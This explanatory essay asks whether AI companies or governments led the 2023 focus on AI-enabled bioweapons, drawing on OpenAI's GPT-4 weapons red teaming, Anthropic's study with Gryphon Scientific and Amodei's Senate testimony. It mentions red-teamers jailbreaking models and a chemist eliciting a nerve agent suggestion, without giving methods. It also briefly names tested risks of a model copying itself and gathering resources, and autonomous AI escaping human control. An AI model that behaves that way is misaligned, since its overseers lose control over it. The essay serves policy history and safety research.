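# Whether AI companies or governments led the turn to biosecurity in 2023

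## The events of 2023 and what it means to have led them

In 2023 the risk that an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help someone make a biological weapon became a leading concern of AI companies and the American and British governments. Companies brought in biology specialists to test their chatbots. The White House obtained voluntary promises, which named biosecurity as a priority, from seven companies. President Biden signed an executive order that assigned related work to federal agencies, and Britain put the subject on the agenda of an international summit. AI companies were still concerned in June 2026, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft jointly warned Congress about AI and bioweapons, according to Fortune's *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (2026).

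Whether AI companies or governments led the turn to biosecurity in 2023 is disputed, and the answer bears on what companies are likely to do next. A company that took up biosecurity for its own reasons has grounds to go on testing when officials lose interest, while one that was only meeting an official request may stop.

### Terms

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT-4 model behind it; Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude; and Google DeepMind. The White House promises of July 2023 used "frontier" more narrowly. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary by Ee and O'Brien for the research organisation GovAI, noted that the promises covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", meaning models nobody had yet released.

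Biological misuse means using an AI model to help plan, make or release a harmful biological agent. Biosecurity covers the measures that keep biological knowledge, materials and tools from causing harm. One measure is synthesis screening, in which DNA and RNA suppliers check who their customers are and what they order. Most of the argument in 2023 was about chatbots, but some specialists worried more about biological design tools, which are specialised models that design or predict proteins, genomes and other biological structures.

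Until then, people who spoke of harm from a chatbot mostly meant offensive or false text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* lists the known risks of earlier and smaller language models, starting with harmful content such as hate speech and advice on planning attacks, then social bias and insecure computer code. For *OpenAI's red team*, a Financial Times article, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the people who tested GPT-4 and reported that the company was looking for toxicity, prejudice and linguistic bias. One tester compared the model's English and Farsi answers about women and head coverings. Others looked for dangerous scientific knowledge, and a chemist got the model to suggest a new nerve agent.

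That work is an example of red teaming, in which people try to make a model produce harmful output so they can learn what it is capable of. The term comes from security work, where a red team plays the attacker. A company can use its own staff or hire outsiders, and it normally uses the results to retrain the model before release. Red teaming does not measure how many people would try to misuse the model, and OpenAI wrote that the people who tested its model for weapons risks had not set out to estimate this.

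A system card is a developer's published report on a model's risks, the tests the developer ran and the safeguards it added. System cards are useful for a history of who did what because they carry a public date and often describe work done months earlier.

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Officials and companies often treat these as one class of hazard, so the abbreviation can mislead anyone tracing the concern about biology in particular. The nerve agent in Murgia's article was a chemical weapon, so the article is evidence that OpenAI tested for CBRN risks, but only indirect evidence of how much attention the company paid to pathogens.

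Uplift is the extra help a model gives a would-be attacker beyond what other sources provide. If a chatbot names a public database that any search engine would also find, the uplift is close to zero, even if the subject is alarming. OpenAI's testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours. OpenAI later tried to measure uplift in biology directly, and in early 2024 the news site Semafor reported the company's conclusion that GPT-4 posed "at most" a slight risk.

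### Timeline

- August 2022: OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 and begins to recruit outside testers.
- 8 March 2023: Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND, warns a Senate committee that AI could help in designing biological weapons.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4 and its system card.
- May 2023: Vice President Kamala Harris meets the heads of leading AI companies.
- July 2023: Two senators propose a bipartisan bill to examine whether AI could ease the development of bioweapons.
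- 21 July 2023: The White House announces voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.
- 25 July 2023: Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, warns a Senate subcommittee about biological attacks.
- 26 July 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launch the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
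- 1–2 November 2023: Britain holds the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

### Three answers

On one account, the companies led. OpenAI was recruiting testers almost a year before the White House announcement. Amodei told the senators that Anthropic had spent the previous six months studying the problem with biosecurity experts (Kasperowicz, *AI could deliver bioweapons capabilities to bad actors, safety chief warns*, 2023), so the study would have begun around January 2023. If this account is right, some company work should predate any official interest, and officials should have learned of the danger from the companies.

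A rival account is that governments led. States worried about biological weapons long before chatbots existed, and officials could have seen without prompting from companies that a powerful new source of scientific advice might matter. The White House got seven competitors to agree to a single text. It then went further with the executive order, which tasked agencies with assessing how AI could raise or reduce biosecurity risks, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. Evidence for this account would show that officials were concerned before companies voiced concern, and that companies began or changed programmes after officials asked them to.

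The remaining possibility is that both sides took the concern from the same advisers. Amodei himself described outside experts as playing a large part in Anthropic's study. Some organisations, including the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, dealt regularly with both companies and governments. The Center's *Advancing Governance Models for Frontier for AIxBio* (2023) records a meeting it held on 29 November 2023, where industry, government and non-governmental organisations discussed AI and biology. The meeting came after Bletchley, so it cannot explain anything in the timeline, but it does show the sort of channel a common source would need. Making the case for 2022 and early 2023 would require evidence that the same people or organisations were advising a company and a government before either had made the risk a priority.

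The accounts are partly compatible, since an adviser might have persuaded one company, which then persuaded the White House. It is also possible that no one led. Company staff and officials could each have tried the new models, been struck by how well they answered science questions, and separately drawn the same conclusion.

### Five tests of leading

Much of the disagreement comes from people using "led" to mean different things. Two people may agree on every fact, yet one says OpenAI led because it tested first and the other says the White House led because it got seven companies to sign. The table separates five claims that people might mean by "led".

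| Test | Question | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Acting first | Who did something about the risk earliest? | Dates of hiring, testing, funding, testimony |
| Giving it priority | Who ranked the risk above other risks? | Order and wording of lists, money, staff, power to stop a release |
| Independent start | Who acted unasked, and without trying to meet or forestall an expected demand? | What the actor knew of others' wishes at the time |
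| Passing it on | Who brought the concern to the other side? | Briefings, testimony, shared documents, people who changed jobs |
| Counterfactual | Would the other side have done it anyway? | The other side's earlier plans, and its conduct once the influence ended |

A company or government can be the first to act on a risk and still give it little weight. OpenAI recruited testers from thirteen fields, including biorisk, education, law and economics. Its system card lists twelve areas of risk, and a single entry on weapons proliferation covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI said it did not intend the list as a ranking, so the entry's position doesn't show how much weight the company gave it. This evidence favors OpenAI on acting first but doesn't settle how much priority it gave biorisk.

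By contrast, the White House acted nearly a year after OpenAI started recruiting, but its July commitments singled out cybersecurity and biosecurity as priority areas for testing. An actor that starts late can therefore still be the one that makes a risk a priority. Even so, a stated priority may have little effect. A test that can delay a model's release is better evidence of priority, and Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the commitments did not explain how red-teaming results would affect release decisions.

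Independence is harder to establish than order, because it depends on motive. A company that expects regulation might begin testing early so that it has results to show regulators. It would have acted first, but not independently. An agency with decades of work in biodefence might turn to AI independently, even if it did so some months after the companies. Direct evidence of motive comes mostly from interested parties, since companies tend to present their safety work as voluntary and their critics tend to present it as strategy. Dates can help to show that a company acted independently, but not to rule it out. The earlier it acted, and the fewer signs there were at the time that any official wanted it to, the less plausible it is that it was responding to pressure.

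OpenAI published its account of the weapons tests in March 2023, so before then the tests could have influenced officials only if someone told them privately. Amodei testified to the Senate four days after the White House announced commitments that already named biosecurity. His testimony cannot have led to its inclusion, although earlier conversations might have, and the testimony could still have affected the executive order three months later. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also called for regulation of models "that could help create novel biological agents", as quoted by the Belfer Center.

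On 1 November 2023, Harris spoke publicly of AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger millions of lives, according to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023). Companies, researchers and senators had been saying similar things for months, so her speech is a case of amplification, which means giving reach, money or legal force to a priority that someone else had already set.

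The counterfactual test can overturn a result on all the others. Suppose a company discovers a risk, makes it its top priority without prompting, and briefs the White House, which then acts. If officials had already drafted the same policy, the briefing made no difference. When a company and a government have a common source, such as an adviser who persuaded each separately, either would have acted without the other. Amplification can have the opposite result. A government that borrows a priority from one company and presses it on six others has originated nothing, but it may be the only reason the six adopted it.

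Evidence about what would have happened in 2023 if either AI companies or governments had not acted can only be indirect. The closest thing to an experiment came in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order. Work that continued afterwards is less likely to have depended on the order, although other laws and governments still applied pressure.

### Noticing a problem and getting it taken up

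A standard account in political science of why officials attend to some problems and neglect others comes from John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of the United States federal government. Kingdon described three largely separate streams of activity. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, summarises them as a problem stream of issues competing for officials' attention, a policy stream of ideas and solutions developed inside and outside government, and a political stream of conditions that affect what gets attention. An issue reaches the agenda when the streams join. This usually requires a policy window, a brief period in which change is possible, and a policy entrepreneur, someone who spends time, energy and resources tying a favoured solution to a current problem.

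Because the streams are separate, a solution can be older than the problem it ends up solving. Matheny's testimony partly fits this pattern, since it used AI as a new argument for a familiar proposal, spending on biodefence. His last recommendation to the senators was to increase investment in biosecurity and biodefence, arguing that AI might be used to design pathogens far more destructive than natural ones.

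Kingdon wrote that ideas "come from anywhere" and that an item rises on the agenda because the climate in government is receptive to ideas of that kind, whatever their source. If so, who first noticed the biological risk explains little about why the White House acted on it in July 2023. ChatGPT had become famous over the preceding winter, and the administration was meeting the heads of AI companies by May. A warning that would have interested a few specialists in 2021 now had an audience that wanted to hear about the dangers of AI.

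An issue can also reach the agenda without becoming policy. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) reserves "adoption" for the point at which officials choose one of several competing ideas and formally make it public policy. By that standard, a Senate hearing puts a risk on the agenda, and an executive order adopts measures against it. The July commitments fall somewhere in between, because the White House chose the priorities but the companies remained free to ignore them. Different actors may have led at each stage.

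The biological risk was unusual in reaching the policy agenda without a disaster. In Kingdon's framework, a sudden event often draws attention to a problem. Semafor recalled an example from 1995, when the Oklahoma City bombing led Senator Dianne Feinstein to seek a ban on publishing bomb recipes on the internet. Homemade bombs had by then killed hundreds of people. In 2023 there was no known victim of an AI-assisted biological attack, and some specialists thought the danger overstated. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who had interviewed former weapons scientists from the United States and the Soviet Union, told Semafor that turning a pathogen into a weapon takes hands-on skill that a chatbot cannot pass on. Rocco Casagrande, whose firm Gryphon Scientific had tested Claude for Anthropic, said that the models were more capable in science than he had expected. Officials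 had to rely on the judgement of such specialists when deciding whether to act.

That makes expert advisers more important than they would be after a widely reported attack. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015), in *Who Is a Stream*, tried to fill a gap in Kingdon's account by asking which groups are active in each stream. They assigned the problem stream to epistemic communities, networks of experts who share a body of knowledge and a view of what is wrong. Biosecurity specialists who knew one another and advised both companies and governments would fit this description and would be a common source in the sense used here.

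Kingdon's framework has limits as a guide to 2023. Critics say researchers apply it loosely, and DeLeo and colleagues cite a literature review which found that its users share a vocabulary but not always definitions. With three streams and a window to draw on, researchers can make almost any sequence of events fit after the fact. The framework also describes governments, so Kingdon had no reason to ask why a private company would pay biologists to question its own product, and his political stream has no obvious equivalent inside a firm. His account can help explain how a concern reached the White House from experts or companies, but it is much weaker at explaining why companies had the concern in the first place.

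### A worked example: March 2023

Who came first depends on whether one dates public statements or conduct. On 8 March 2023 Matheny told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that AI posed security challenges for which the country was unprepared. *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, the published testimony, listed the design of advanced biological weapons among them (Matheny, 2023). Six days later OpenAI published a system card describing its tests of whether GPT-4 could help with biological and other weapons. The warning to Congress was the earlier public statement, but OpenAI had begun recruiting testers in August 2022, about seven months before the testimony.

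The seven-month gap is uncertain because August 2022 is when OpenAI began to recruit testers in general, and a specialist in biological risk may have joined later. The comparison is also uneven, since it sets the start of OpenAI's work against the day Matheny spoke. Before joining RAND, Matheny had already served in the White House, on the National Security Council and in the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and had directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which develops technology for American intelligence agencies. A fair comparison would set OpenAI's first tests against officials' first work on AI and biology, or the first company statement against the first official one.

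The dates don't show that either document influenced the other. Matheny testified six days before the card was published, when OpenAI's tests were already complete, so his testimony could not have prompted them, and the card was not yet public when he spoke. Both documents also treated biology as one subject among several. Matheny listed biological weapons third, after cyber weapons and disinformation, and made biosecurity the last of his eight recommendations. OpenAI wrote in the card that its way of finding testers probably favoured the risks that were "top of mind" among academics and at AI firms. This suggests that the two documents had a shared origin, since the company was drawing, at least in part, on an existing concern.

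It is unclear whether Matheny's testimony should count as a government statement. He spoke to a government committee as the head of RAND, a private non-profit organisation, and said that the opinions were his own. But RAND at the time managed four research centres for the federal government, one for the Department of Homeland Security and three for the Department of Defense. If his testimony counts as a government statement, the government spoke publicly six days before the companies did; if he was instead an outside adviser, it is evidence that both drew on a common source.

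### Which government

"Government" covers several bodies with different powers and timetables. Congress heard Matheny in March and Amodei in July, and two of its members introduced a bill, but neither a hearing nor an unpassed bill binds anyone. The White House could act without Congress, and it called in company heads in May and announced their promises in July. Agencies had their own concerns. Ee and O'Brien noted that senior American cybersecurity officials were worried about AI-planned cyberattacks and the theft of models, and that the government had already briefed leading companies on how to protect themselves. This is evidence that officials and companies were in early contact about security, but not that they discussed biology.

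The agenda for Britain's November summit included the spread of information that could undermine biosecurity, according to Science Business, a news outlet covering research policy. The outlet observed before the summit that policymakers in at least the United States and Britain had begun to take notice. A British official who came to the subject late might have learned of it from the US government, a company or a British scientist, and evidence that the US government started early would not show that the British government did too.

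The companies did not all act together either. All seven signed the July commitments, but five days later four of them launched the Frontier Model Forum without Amazon, Meta and Inflection. The public record of companies' work on biological risk before July 2023 comes mainly from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the case that companies led rests mainly on those two.

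## OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 for weapons risks

The case that companies led usually begins with OpenAI, which described its weapons tests in public four months before the White House announced the July 2023 commitments. The argument runs as follows:

1. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for biological misuse before any government asked it to.
2. A company that tests its product for a risk treats that risk as a priority.
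3. So the priority was OpenAI's own.

The conclusion that OpenAI led the turn to biosecurity depends on both premises. If an official had asked for the tests, OpenAI would have been following a government. If testing for a risk does not show that a company prioritizes it, OpenAI may have started early on a risk it considered minor, and someone else may have made that risk a priority.

### How OpenAI set up the tests

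OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and engaged more than 50. Their fields included biorisk, chemistry, nuclear risks, fairness and healthcare. Some safety work started earlier, on unfinished versions of GPT-4, but OpenAI did not say which risks that work covered.

The experts worked with early versions of GPT-4. One, which OpenAI called GPT-4-early, could follow instructions but had few safety measures. Much of what OpenAI reported about GPT-4's risks describes this version, which answered many requests that the version released in March 2023 would refuse.

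Testers examined whether GPT-4 could give useful information to someone who wanted to develop, acquire or disperse chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Their comparison of GPT-4 with search engines was an early, informal measurement of uplift. OpenAI did not publish the number of questions or how long each search took. It gave a single result for all four domains, so the reported saving of several hours might have come from chemical or nuclear questions rather than biological ones.

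### What the tests found

OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough to make a weapon. An attacker would also need materials and laboratory equipment, which export controls and licensing rules often make hard to get. The main danger it identified was that GPT-4 could speed up an attacker's research by finding public but obscure information and explaining it in terms a non-expert would understand. OpenAI thought this would most help individuals and groups without scientific training.

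OpenAI reported only a few findings specific to biology. GPT-4 could identify mutations that change a pathogen's ability to cause disease, and it could rework some known biochemical compounds, including harmful ones. Testers could not get it to engineer new biochemical substances. Many answers across the four domains were too vague to use, impractical or wrong, and longer answers were more likely to contain errors. The model did worse when testers asked for multi-step instructions, which someone trying to build a weapon would need. OpenAI also said that inaccurate answers often sounded persuasive, so a user without training might not notice the errors.

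The weapons section of the GPT-4 system card contains one sample question, about where to find the gene sequences of anthrax toxins. The finished model named a public database. OpenAI included the answer as an example of information that is available online and too general for recreating a dangerous substance.

### What testers told the press

The testers who spoke to journalists differed on how dangerous GPT-4 was. Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, interviewed Lauren Kahn, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who studied how AI might affect the risk of unintended war. Kahn had spent about ten hours testing the model, mostly in a version without safety training, to see whether it was much more dangerous than Google. She found the detailed, procedural style of its answers slightly new, but said, "I didn't think it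 was that scary."

Kahn's account is weak evidence about biology, because she mainly tested whether GPT-4 could help with disinformation, hacking and the corruption of military data. She was also less relaxed about some of those subjects. Murgia reported two weeks later that Kahn had not expected such a detailed guide to a cyberattack on military systems. But Kahn and other security testers found that the model's answers became considerably safer over the months of testing.

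Andrew White, the chemist who got GPT-4 to suggest a new nerve agent, was more worried than Kahn. He told Murgia that there was already a "significant risk of people doing dangerous chemistry". His result seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. White probably got a different result because he had connected GPT-4 to outside sources, including scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI described a similar experiment in which a tester gave the model tools to search the literature and check chemical catalogues. The model found purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. OpenAI acknowledged that the same method could find alternatives to dangerous compounds, though neither experiment involved a pathogen.

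Specialists in weapons and AI risk who commented on the results were also fairly calm. John Burden, who studied how to evaluate AI systems at the University of Cambridge, told Gaulkin that research might not be the biggest obstacle for someone seeking such a weapon, although he worried that GPT-4 could shorten that work. Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks, an American research organisation, said the model didn't seem to provide the scientific steps after acquiring material, such as developing a pathogen and finding a way to spread it.

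None of the testers in either article was a biologist. Murgia named fourteen testers and their fields, which included hate speech, labour economics and the teaching of writing. White, a computational chemist with an interest in drug design, was the closest to biology. Gaulkin wrote that other testers specialised in chemical weapons and in verifying nuclear warheads. OpenAI listed biorisk among the fields it recruited from, so it presumably had testers with that background, but neither article can be used to check OpenAI's summary of what they found.

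Gaulkin could not get details of the weapons tests from any tester, and the OpenAI researchers who ran them were unavailable for comment. Sarah Shoker, the OpenAI research scientist credited with that work, wrote on Twitter that the company wanted to inform well-meaning readers without helping bad actors. That is a good reason to withhold the questions and answers, but it is less clear why OpenAI also withheld the number of questions, which would have helped readers judge how thorough the comparison with search engines was. Gaulkin wrote that there had been no rigorous test of GPT-4's speed against other methods, though he may have been referring only to Kahn's work.

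### Whether biology was a priority

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for weapons risks along with other risks, and the fact that it tested for them all does not show which worried the company most. That would require comparing how much it spent on testing each risk, what it measured most carefully and which failures would have delayed the launch. At least part of this comparison is possible.

The best evidence that OpenAI took biology seriously is its description of how it chose what to test. OpenAI wrote that it began with a hypothesis about which areas "may be the highest risk", tested those, and adjusted as it went. Including biorisk therefore meant treating it as a possible source of serious harm. But biorisk was one of thirteen fields, and weapons proliferation as a whole was one of twelve risk areas, so OpenAI did not necessarily rank biology near the top. Anthropic, by contrast, later devoted a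 separate study to biology.

OpenAI measured some other risks more systematically. It built automated tests of how often GPT-4 produced unwanted content, and used them to compare successive versions of the model during training. The categories it named were hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice, and it said it had aimed the tests at areas identified as high risk. "Illicit advice" may have included some questions about weapons, since an appendix to the card has a content category for "violent wrongdoing or weapons". OpenAI did not describe an automated test for biology.

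Software or an ordinary reviewer can usually recognise hate speech, but judging whether a laboratory method would work takes a specialist. OpenAI may have relied on conversations with experts because it had no good way to automate that judgement. The lack of a number is therefore only modest evidence that OpenAI gave weapons risks low priority.

Other parts of the card are harder to explain in this way:

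- **Training data.** OpenAI filtered erotic text out of the material it used to train GPT-4. It did not describe a similar filter for information about weapons or pathogens.
- **Main findings.** In the overview at the front of the card, OpenAI discussed privacy, cybersecurity, illegal activity and the model's ability to copy itself and gather resources. It did not discuss biological weapons there, although the abstract refers briefly to "dual-use capabilities", meaning abilities with both civilian and military applications.
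- **Future research.** OpenAI ended by encouraging more work on economic effects, public participation, risky behaviour such as long-term planning, and methods for understanding how models work. Neither weapons nor biology is on the list.

Much of the biological information that could help an attacker is also useful to students and doctors, so a filter for biology would have had a drawback that a filter for erotic text did not. OpenAI could have mentioned biology in the overview or the research list without this drawback, in a single sentence. Its omission suggests that in March 2023 the company did not see biological misuse as one of GPT-4's most important risks.

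The outside testing was also cheap. According to Murgia, the experts each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model, and most of those she interviewed earned about $100 an hour. If those figures held for 50 testers, the testing took 500 to 2,000 hours and cost $50,000 to $200,000, and biology accounted for only part of that. This excludes the time of OpenAI's own staff, which may have cost much more.

Defenders of OpenAI can reply that its decision to do any expert weapons testing was significant, because such testing was new in a product release. Burden supported this view. He told Gaulkin that policy papers had discussed such risks as a future threat, but that he could not recall another developer describing the results of testing a specific system for them. His praise carries some weight because he was not an ally of the company. He had signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing models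 more powerful than GPT-4, and he warned that companies testing their own products can feel pressure to hide problems.

The testing also led OpenAI to collect extra training data to teach the model to refuse requests for help making dangerous chemicals. In one of the card's examples, GPT-4-early answered a request about making a dangerous chemical at home, and the released version refused it.

The reply shows that OpenAI paid more attention to weapons than companies usually had. The main change was the subject, because OpenAI had already used outside specialists to test DALL·E 2, its image generator, in the spring of 2022. But a company can do more about a risk than anyone did before and still rank it below other risks. The White House commitments later singled out biosecurity, which OpenAI had not done in the card.

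The card also does not link the weapons tests to a decision about release. OpenAI spent at least six months on safety work before launching GPT-4, and said it did so partly because it feared speeding up a race between developers. It wrote in general terms that sufficiently dangerous capabilities would require assurance of safety, but it did not name a biology result that would have stopped the launch. OpenAI later linked test results to release decisions in its Preparedness Framework.

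### Whether a government had asked

OpenAI did not mention a government request in its account of the tests, and neither Murgia nor Gaulkin reported one. This supports the first premise but does not prove it. A private conversation with an official in early 2022 might not have appeared in a system card, and OpenAI had no obligation to disclose it.

OpenAI said it chose these areas for reasons "including but not limited to" risks already observed in language models and other AI systems, and users' growing interest in applying language models to certain fields. It may have had other reasons, but neither of these fits biological weapons well. Nobody had seen a chatbot contribute to a biological attack. Users' interest in science and medicine might explain why OpenAI wanted a biologist, but not why it wanted one who specialised in biorisk.

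OpenAI's earlier statements on misuse don't provide the missing information. In March 2022, OpenAI wrote in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most". The other lessons in its summary were that existing tests had limitations and that safety research had commercial benefits. In joint recommendations on deploying language models that year, OpenAI advised developers to document known weaknesses, such as bias and insecure code. In August 2022, it was recruiting for tests that would cover biological weapons.

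GPT-4 may be part of the explanation. It was more capable than its predecessors, and OpenAI wrote that its additional capabilities created new kinds of risk. Staff who saw a sharp improvement in its scientific answers could have decided to call in specialists without outside prompting. The company may instead have been concerned for some time without saying so in its public advice, which dealt with models already on the market.

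OpenAI might also have been trying to forestall a demand it expected, in which case it did not start independently. Sam Altman was calling for more regulation of AI by the time of the launch, according to Gaulkin, and Murgia wrote that the red team was meant to address widespread fears about powerful AI systems. But both articles date from spring 2023, several months after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI started recruiting before that release, when it faced much less public attention. The timing makes it more likely that the company acted on its own judgement, though it could still have been preparing for rules it expected eventually.

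The argument's conclusion that the concern was OpenAI's own is more doubtful, because OpenAI admitted that it probably favoured risks already prominent among academics and at AI firms. Most of the people it recruited also had ties to English-speaking Western countries, such as the United States, Canada and Britain. If people in that community were already discussing biological misuse, OpenAI was early to test for the risk but did not originate the concern. The admission concerns academics and companies, so it does not support the view that governments led. It fits better with the view that companies and governments drew on a common source.

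The card's acknowledgements support that possibility, since OpenAI thanked Jason Matheny, the RAND president, for his input on drafts. Matheny, who testified to the Senate in March 2023, was therefore in contact with OpenAI about the card. He may have known some of the test results when he testified, but OpenAI did not say when he read a draft. One of the card's references has an access date of 17 March, so OpenAI was still editing it after the launch on 14 March. Matheny's input on drafts does not show that he suggested what to test. Showing that he or another adviser influenced OpenAI's choice of biology would require evidence of contact before August 2022.

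## Anthropic's biology study and its reasons for choosing biology

Anthropic is the strongest example of a company giving biology priority in 2023. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for weapons risks along with many other subjects, but Anthropic devoted a six-month study to biological misuse and changed its product in response. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told the Senate that safety testing should put such risks first.

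Anthropic began the study in early 2023, a few months before Vice President Harris met the heads of AI companies. Given that timing, the company could well have started it without government prompting, but its own explanations suggest that it was thinking about governments as well as biology.

### How the study worked

The most detailed account comes from Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon Scientific, whom Bloomberg's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes as a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023), which he sent that December to an AI forum convened by Senator Chuck Schumer, he wrote that Anthropic "originally approached us" to red-team its models. He said Gryphon began working with language model developers in February 2023. He did not give a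 separate date for the Anthropic work, but Amodei mentioned six months to the Senate in late July, which implies nearly the same starting point.

Anthropic approached Gryphon, so Gryphon evidently did not have to persuade it to study biology. It is less clear how Anthropic got the idea, and an outside adviser could have suggested biology or recommended Gryphon.

Gryphon's staff, who had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology, wrote a rubric of several dozen questions covering what an attacker would need to know at each stage, from early planning to release. A language model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, so the team asked each question at least ten times. This showed which questions the model could answer reliably.

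Gryphon also tested whether models were improving. With the developers' help, it used versions that simulated the performance of models from several months or a year earlier, asking more than a dozen questions 10,000 times. These versions did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that the mistakes he saw in 2023 would probably become less common in the next generation of models.

Anthropic reported in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) that it had spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts. The experts used a secure version of the model without the public version's monitoring, and they learned to "jailbreak" it, or get around its refusals. Anthropic and the experts first defined what information would be dangerous, and how accurate and frequent it would have to be. An attacker usually needs many correct pieces of information in sequence, so one alarming answer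 was not enough.

The 150 hours of expert time was a modest amount, about six hours a week over six months. OpenAI's testers each spent 10 to 40 hours on GPT-4, so 150 hours matches the work of roughly four to fifteen of them. OpenAI may have had several testers working on biology, in which case the two companies could have used similar amounts of expert time on the subject. The total also leaves out the work of Anthropic's own staff. What Anthropic did with the results is better evidence of how much it prioritized biology.

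### Findings and safeguards

Casagrande reported that leading models gave some useful and accurate information at every stage the questions covered. The models answered almost all the questions correctly at least some of the time, and some important ones nearly always.

Anthropic reported more cautiously that its model sometimes gave expert-level answers, but not often in most of the areas studied. The company thought that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work compared with the internet alone, and might enable some tasks that would otherwise be impossible. It called these effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast".

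Anthropic then changed Claude's training so that the model could better tell harmful uses of biology from harmless ones. It also added classifiers, programs that check text for dangerous content, to make it harder for a user to collect a series of expert answers. By the time of the hearing, the public version of Claude had these safeguards. Anthropic later engaged Gryphon again, this time to work out which kinds of biological misuse its models most needed to refuse. Gryphon held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts, who considered harms other than weapons, such as damage to ecosystems.

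Casagrande acknowledged the main limitation, which was that nobody had yet run a controlled comparison large enough to establish how much a language model would help an attacker. The red teaming could show what a model knew but could not measure this uplift. A planning experiment that RAND ran with Gryphon's help had too few teams to settle the question. Anthropic listed a comparison with search engines among the experiments it still wanted to run, so its statement about speeding up an attacker was largely expert judgement.

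A company can prioritize a risk on weak evidence, so this limitation does not count against Anthropic on that test. But it makes the company's motives harder to infer, because Anthropic had no measurement of uplift when it chose biology and must have had other reasons.

One possible reason is that the models had recently improved. Casagrande wrote that if Gryphon had done the study a year earlier, it would probably have found the risk low, because the models then did not understand scientific concepts. Anthropic's staff worked with the models every day and could have noticed the improvement before they contacted Gryphon. If they did, the improvement would be enough to explain the study's timing without any political reason.

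### Amodei's testimony

Amodei testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 25 July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) grouped the risks of AI by when he expected them to arrive. Short-term risks, such as bias, misinformation and breaches of privacy, were already present or about to be. Medium-term risks were two to three years away. By then, he thought, models might be good enough at science and engineering for people to use them to cause large-scale destruction, "particularly in the domain of biology". Long-term risks came from increasingly autonomous systems that might escape human control and, at the extreme, threaten humanity as a whole.

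He asked the senators to focus on the medium term. He said models could already fill in some of the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a "substantial risk" that in two to three years they would fill in all of them unless developers added safeguards.

This forecast was an extrapolation. Amodei estimated that the number of chips in a training run was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and that algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Multiplying these estimates gives annual growth of about 6 to 20 times in the effective computing power behind a new model. Amodei gave no rule for converting computing power into knowledge of biology, and relied for that step on the study, in which newer and larger models had done better.

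He also asked for legislation requiring new models to pass a set of safety tests before release. He said national security risks, such as those involving biology, cyber systems and radiological materials, "should have top priority in testing" because they were imminent and severe. The tests "could also" cover bias, misinformation and privacy. Amodei thus gave legislators a ranking of risks that they could have written into law, whereas OpenAI had said that its own list was not a ranking. He accepted that strict tests might slow AI development substantially.

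Amodei said Anthropic had already briefed American officials privately. The Washington Times (2023) reported that the company had given a similar warning at a meeting with the United Nations Security Council earlier that month.

Reuters reported that senators of both parties were alarmed and focused on the possibility of a biological attack. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), is more mixed. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, cited the biological forecast in his opening statement, but none of the four senators in the first round of questions asked about biology. Blumenthal asked about elections, Josh Hawley about Google's investment in Anthropic, Amy Klobuchar about faked images and scams, and Marsha Blackburn about privacy and musicians' earnings. Blumenthal later returned to pandemic viruses, but mainly as an example of what a superhuman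 AI might create by itself.

### Whether Anthropic started independently

Neither Casagrande nor Anthropic mentioned a government request for the study. The study also began several weeks before Matheny's testimony on 8 March. When Amodei cited that testimony in July, he said only that it raised similar concerns.

The senators' questions are also evidence that Anthropic was not simply supplying what politicians wanted. Even in July, after months of public debate about AI, they asked mostly about subjects other than biology. The day before the hearing, Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to President Biden asking for more commitments from AI companies. According to The Washington Times, he wanted them to address faked intimate images, facial recognition, social scoring and cyber threats. A company guessing in February what Congress would ask about could more easily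 have chosen elections or privacy. This evidence is weaker for the White House and the security agencies, whose officials might have had different worries and voiced them less publicly.

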